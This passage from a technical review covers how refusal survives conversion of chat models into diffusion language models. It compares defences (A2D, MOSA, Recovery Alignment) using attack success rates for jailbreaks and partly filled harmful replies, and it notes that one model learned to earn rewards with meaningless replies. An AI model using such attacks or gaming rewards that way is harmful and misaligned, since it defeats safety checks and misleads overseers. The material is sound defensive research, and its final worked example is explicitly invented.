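The sharp left turn argument is about a model's goals, while refusal is a narrow behavior that a model can show because it learned to answer certain requests with certain words. Soares anticipated this kind of evidence and wrote that a language model's success at answering moral questions provides little evidence about how hard alignment is. By that standard, Fast-dLLM v2's refusals provide little evidence either. Soares wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change this view, as could systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.

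Conversion is also a mild change in some respects, since it keeps most of the network's structure. If refusal had collapsed, that would have been strong evidence that safety training is fragile. Refusal's survival is weaker evidence that safety training would withstand a larger change.

Converted models also gain little new capability, though the original argument depends on such a gain. Dream is a partial exception. Ye and colleagues report that Dream-Base solved 81% of a set of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5, and did better on two other planning tasks. This improvement is real but falls far short of mastering physics. Conversion doesn't produce it automatically either, since DiffusionGemma solved none of the Sudoku puzzles its developers tried until they fine-tuned it for the task.

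*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that the success rate of automated attacks on Google's Gemma models rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the first generation to handle images, then fell by 21.3 points with Gemma 4, which also handles images. The paper suggests that the changes needed for images disrupted what Gemma 3 had learned about safety, but it didn't test this. Each generation also had its own training, so the comparison doesn't show whether safety behavior survived from one model to the next.

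Tests of converted models would come closer to the original argument if they measured more than refusal. Li, Sovrano and colleagues also measured how often models sided with a user against the correct answer, and how often they relied on stereotypes when a question gave too little information. In the new format, Gemini 3 Flash's first rate rose from 52.0% to 68.7%, and its second from 2.0% to 15.7%. Both benchmarks use ordinary questions, so researchers could run them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2 without new training.

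## Keeping or restoring refusal during conversion

Developers can protect refusal when they choose the source checkpoint, when they choose the training data, when they do safety training afterward, and when they test whether the model is ready. The evidence on these choices comes from separate experiments, mostly on finished diffusion models rather than models still being converted.

### Starting from a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint

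Developers who start from a base checkpoint teach refusal after the model has learned to denoise, so the conversion can't erode it. Fairly light fine-tuning after conversion seems to have taught Dream to refuse plain harmful requests. But the developers need their own instruction data, and its quality limits the finished model, as Dream-Instruct's weak performance in mathematics showed.

An instruction-tuned checkpoint already has safety training that the team converting it may be unable to repeat, because developers often release weights without the safety data. *A2D*, for example, could add its safety method only to finished versions of LLaDA and Dream, because those models' alignment pipelines aren't public. Fast-dLLM v2 suggests that a light conversion can leave refusal of direct harmful requests roughly unchanged, but a team that relies on this has to check whether refusal has weakened.

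A large developer with its own safety data seems better off starting from the base checkpoint, because the model then learns every refusal example through the same diffusion process it will use to generate text. A small team converting someone else's chat model will usually do better with the instruction-tuned checkpoint, provided it tests refusal during the conversion.

### Why refusals in the old format may not be enough

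One way to protect refusal is to include refusals in the conversion data, but their format may matter as much as their presence. Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by extending the experiment in which Llama 3 8B learned to use rewritten text but not to refuse reliably in it. They added the same refusals to the training data in either ordinary or rewritten text.

| Refusals in the training data | Harmful-response rate, ordinary text | Harmful-response rate, new format | GSM8K score, new format |
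|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| In ordinary text | 1.7% | 38.3% | 64.0% |
| In the new format | 1.0% | 8.3% | 65.3% |

Training on refusals in ordinary text lowered the rate in the new format by 2 points, well within the variation between training runs. Training on the same refusals in the new format lowered it by 32 points without hurting performance in mathematics. The model already refused nearly everything in ordinary text, so more refusal training there could make little difference.

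A second experiment suggests that this happened because the requests, as written, often failed to trigger a refusal, even though the model could still refuse. When the researchers trained the model to write out each request in ordinary English before replying, the harmful-response rate fell from 40.3% to 14.3%.

This makes the result less worrying for conversion, where the request stays in plain language. Refusals in the old format might transfer better to a converted model than they did to Llama 3 in this experiment. The concern applies most directly to partly filled replies, which were absent from the source model's training.

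### What the new format would be for denoising

Some developers keep the next-token loss during conversion. Training a converted model on refusals with that loss would be the equivalent of Llama 3's practice in ordinary text.

When developers include refusals in the data and use a diffusion loss, the model is automatically trained to refuse in the new format. But in these examples, every visible word of the reply comes from a refusal. To learn to handle partly filled harmful replies, the model needs training on harmful replies with some words blanked out, with a reward for not completing them.

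Nobody seems to have compared these formats during a conversion. *A2D* provides the nearest evidence, having fine-tuned finished diffusion models on different kinds of data. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to plain requests and to replies that already contained harmful text with gaps to fill.

| Added training | LLaDA, plain | LLaDA, partly filled | Dream, plain | Dream, partly filled |
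|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 82.9% | 0.2% | 84.4% |
| Helpful answers only | 44.0% | 78.8% | 31.5% | 89.4% |
| Refusals only | 5.0% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| Preference pairs | 2.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| A2D | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training LLaDA on refusals with randomly masked tokens cut its rate of harmful responses to plain requests by about two-thirds, but barely changed the rate when the reply was already partly filled in. So ordinary refusals don't seem to protect a partly filled reply, even when the model learns them by denoising.

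Converting a chat model without refusals in the data could make it less safe. In the row for helpful answers, Dream's rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from almost zero to 31.5%, although all the training examples were safe. The data apparently included harmless answers to requests that look harmful, which probably weaken refusal more than ordinary instruction data does.

Training on refusals alone also lowered Dream's average score on two mathematics and science tests from 57.2 to 46.9. After this training, Dream answered only 4.3% of 70 long, harmless requests that look harmful, down from 14.3%. The training data therefore needs to combine refusals with helpful answers, including answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

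### Preference training after conversion

LLaDA2.0 is the largest example of alignment training after conversion. Bie and colleagues used direct preference optimization on 1.5 million pairs of replies, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The standard method compares the probabilities a model gives to the two replies. A diffusion model has no practical way to calculate these exactly, so the team blanked out random words in each reply and measured how well the model restored them. The loss for one pair is

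$$L = -\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [\Delta B_{\text{preferred}} - \Delta B_{\text{rejected}}]\big)$$

$\Delta B$ measures how much better the model restores a reply than a frozen copy of the model from before this stage does, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, $\Delta B$ is zero for both the preferred and the rejected reply, and the loss is 0.69. If $\Delta B$ then rises to 5 for the preferred reply and falls to −5 for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.31.

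Whether preference training teaches refusal depends on the pairs used. Bie and colleagues list general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following among the subjects their pairs cover, but not safety, so LLaDA2.0 is not evidence that preference training restores refusal.

The table's row for preference pairs is better evidence. *A2D* used a similar loss on pairs of replies, with the safe reply preferred and the harmful one rejected. This nearly halved LLaDA's rate on partly filled replies but lowered Dream's by only 16 points. Each training step also took about three times as much computation as with the other methods. Preference training is a reasonable way to teach refusal of plain requests, but it leaves Dream with most of its weakness on partly filled replies.

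### Training the model to end a harmful reply

A2D trains a diffusion model to stop by producing the end-of-text marker wherever it is writing something harmful. Models already use this token to end a reply and to fill unused space.

Training uses harmful replies as well as safe ones. For each example, the method blanks out a random share of the words. If the reply is safe, the model learns to restore the missing words, as in ordinary diffusion training. If the reply is harmful, the model learns to fill every blank with the end marker. Given "To forge a prescription, you ___ ___ ___", it learns to put an end marker in all three places. Because the blanks are random, the model practices this on replies that are almost entirely blank, replies that are nearly complete, and replies with gaps anywhere in the text.

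The researchers interpret the result as a harm detector built into the model's predictions. For any context $c$ and any ordinary word $w$,

$$p(\text{end} \mid c) \approx q(c), \qquad p(w \mid c) \approx (1 - q(c)) \, p_{\text{gen}}(w \mid c)$$

where $q(c)$ is the model's estimate that the context is harmful and $p_{\text{gen}}$ is how likely the word would otherwise be. If $q$ is 0.9, the end marker gets a probability of 90% and every ordinary word keeps only a tenth of its usual probability.

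A2D lowered the harmful-response rate on partly filled replies to 1.3% for LLaDA and zero for Dream, the only converted model in the study. The test used 160 requests, so Dream's true rate could still be almost 2%. In a harder test, the model received a harmful reply with only one sentence missing. Dream never supplied the sentence after A2D training, but did so more than 60% of the time after each of the other training methods.

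Capability fell only slightly. Dream's averages dropped by 0.8 points on general knowledge and reasoning and by 1.3 on mathematics and science, and its programming score didn't change. The choice of stop token also affected capability. When the researchers used the word "the" in LLaDA instead of the end marker, safety was similar, but the MMLU score was 55.7 instead of 63.2.

The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The paper reports that models trained with A2D declined none of XSTest's harmless requests. This is surprising for Dream, because Lee and colleagues found that it declined 33% of them without A2D. On the 70 long harmless requests, Dream answered only 12.9% with A2D and 14.3% without it. With A2D, LLaDA's answer rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Anyone repeating these tests should count empty replies as refusals, because a search for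 stock phrases would miss them.

Stopping also gives the user no explanation and can cut a reply off mid-sentence. But the end marker makes harm easy to monitor. Stopping LLaDA-1.5 as soon as the marker's probability at the first blank exceeded 90% made it refuse harmful requests six times faster, and it declined 1.6% of XSTest's harmless requests.

A2D can also be applied to autoregressive models. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the harmful-response rate from 47.5% to zero when someone else had written the opening of the reply. A team could therefore apply A2D to the source checkpoint before conversion. Whether the protection would survive conversion is unknown, and Li and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt it, since the safety training would again take place in the autoregressive format.

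### Putting a refusal in the middle of the reply

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) propose MOSA, which trains a model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of a reply. They reason that attackers can influence the opening of a reply much more easily than the middle. An automated attack on LLaDA succeeded 33% of the time when it aimed at the first token and 2% when it aimed at the 30th. They attribute the difference to LLaDA's strong tendency to write from left to right.

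For each harmful question, the method takes one refusal and one harmful sentence from prepared lists. It then finds where in the middle of the reply the model considers each sentence most likely. The reward is

$$R = \max_k \log p(\text{refusal at } k) - \max_k \log p(\text{harmful sentence at } k)$$

where $k$ is a position between 20 and 60. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. Each refusal ends with an end marker, so even if the opening is harmful, the reply should stop soon afterward. Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes on two Nvidia A100 chips.

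MOSA training reduced LLaDA's harmful-response rate from 65–80% to 4–14% across eight jailbreaks on one test set, as scored by the researchers' own judge. When the same training targeted the opening of the reply instead, the rates were 22–36%. MOSA also lowered scores on GSM8K from 69.8 to 68.3 and on HumanEval from 32.8 to 30.4. It was least effective against jailbreaks that hide a request inside a story.

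These results can be compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that a refusal protects most at the start of a reply, though the two seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues measured where a refusal helps most once it is in place, while MOSA puts the refusal where an attacker is less likely to displace it. Some of MOSA's advantage may also come from incoherent replies rather than clear refusals. Xie and colleagues observed that when a refusal appeared in the middle of a reply that had begun to comply, the rest often became incoherent, which makes the reply less useful to an attacker.

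MOSA's main limitation is that training always starts from a blank reply. Its threat model is also limited to attackers who can only write prompts. The researchers trained only LLaDA, so MOSA has no results on a converted model.

### Recovering from a partly harmful draft

Yamabe and Sakuma train the model on a situation that MOSA leaves out, in which the reply already contains harmful words. Their method, Recovery Alignment, takes a harmful answer, keeps some of its words and blanks out the rest. The model completes the reply, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring completions more likely. The number of harmful words rises steadily over 2,500 training steps, so the model starts with easy cases; starting with the hardest ones worked poorly.

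The table shows how often LLaDA gave harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests. The third column shows results for the same reinforcement learning with every reply starting blank.

| Harmful words already in place | No added training | Same training from blank replies | MOSA | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| About 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| About 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 3.0% |
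| About 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 8.3% |
| About 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 50.7% |

With no harmful words in place, all four versions look safe. With about 16 harmful tokens in place, out of the reply's 128, only Recovery Alignment keeps the rate below 75%. The version in the third column was trained with the same reward and method but without harmful drafts, so practice with those drafts accounts for most of the improvement.

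The method also helped against jailbreaks that only change the prompt. The attack success rate on LLaDA fell from 44.3% to 10.0% under one automated rewording attack, but only from 92.7% to 72.3% under another. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that this training lets a model detect harm it missed in the prompt once harmful words begin to appear in its reply.

LLaDA's average over 11 capability tests hardly changed (52.2 before training, 52.6 after), but its HumanEval score fell from 22.0 to 17.1. That is a difference of about eight of the test's 164 problems, which chance could explain. LLaDA-1.5's HumanEval score also fell, by 2.4 points. Training became unstable when the drafts contained too many harmful words, and the model learned to earn rewards with meaningless replies. A team using this method should therefore read some of the replies as well as check the harmful-response rate.

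A2D looks stronger when the draft is a detailed template with gaps. On JailbreakBench, it lowered LLaDA's rate on such templates from 87.5% to 1.3%, while Recovery Alignment lowered it from 92.0% to 35.7% and MOSA only to 86.7%. The tests' different judges and reply lengths are unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between A2D and Recovery Alignment. A2D's task is easier because it only has to end the reply, whereas Recovery Alignment has to turn a harmful draft into a sensible safe answer. For a team converting a model, A2D also has the advantage of results on Dream, which Yamabe and Sakuma didn't test.

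### One conversion, worked through

Suppose a small team wants to convert a 7-billion-parameter chat model using a recipe like that of Fast-dLLM v2, with 2,500 training steps on 1.3 billion tokens. The source model gives harmful answers to 8% of plain harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. These rates, and the data mix and test results below, are invented.

The team has no large safety dataset, so it starts from the chat model and uses this mix:

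| Data | Share of examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction data | 90% | Learning to denoise without losing capability |
| Harmful requests with refusals | 5% | Practicing refusal with blanks |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers | 5% | Limiting over-refusal |

To get the refusals, the team sends harmful requests to the source model and keeps the replies that decline and contain nothing harmful. It doesn't reuse these requests for testing. If refusals are 5% of the training examples and average 50 tokens, while other replies average 500, refusals make up only about 0.5% of the training tokens. That may be too little, but nobody has measured how much a conversion needs.

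The team tests the model after 250, 625, 1,250, 1,875 and 2,500 steps. Each test has 320 plain harmful requests, along with harmless requests that need long answers. The team ignores a low harmful-response rate if the model can't yet write a coherent long answer.

The stopping rule is to pause the conversion if the model gives at least 16 more harmful replies than the source model did, a rise of 5 percentage points. If the true rate of harmful replies hasn't changed, chance will cause a pause in about 1 test out of 100. If the true rate has risen from 8% to 15%, the rule will trigger a pause in about 4 tests out of 5.

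After 625 steps, the converted model gives 45 harmful replies, compared with 26 from the source model. The team pauses and runs the same weights from left to right, one token at a time. The count is still 44, so the problem is probably in the weights. If it had fallen to about 26, the team would have tried a different sampler first. Instead, the team goes back to the checkpoint from step 250, doubles the share of refusals to 10% and continues. None of the remaining tests causes another pause. If one had, the team would have finished the conversion and tried to restore refusal afterward.

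The final test uses 3,200 harmful requests. Before running it, the team decides to accept the converted model only if the 95% interval rules out a rise of 2 percentage points or more in the rate of harmful replies. The source model gives 256 harmful replies (8.0%) and the converted model gives 269 (8.4%). The difference is 0.4 points with a margin of 1.3, so the true rise is probably no more than 1.7 points and the model passes. With 288 harmful replies (9.0%), it would have failed, because the true rise could have been as high as 2.4 points. Chance could explain that difference too, but failing to detect a loss isn't enough evidence that refusal survived.

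The team also tests the model on 320 partly filled harmful replies, and the model completes 80% of them. The team therefore adds A2D training with about 3,000 examples after the conversion, which is when researchers have tested the method. The model then completes none of the 320 replies, so its true completion rate for such replies is probably below 1%.

A2D could have changed the model's other behavior, so the team repeats the final test and the capability tests. The team also sends the model 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, counting empty replies as refusals. The model now refuses 11% of them, up from 6% before A2D. It rejects this version, returns to the weights from before A2D and repeats the training with more harmless examples that sound dangerous.
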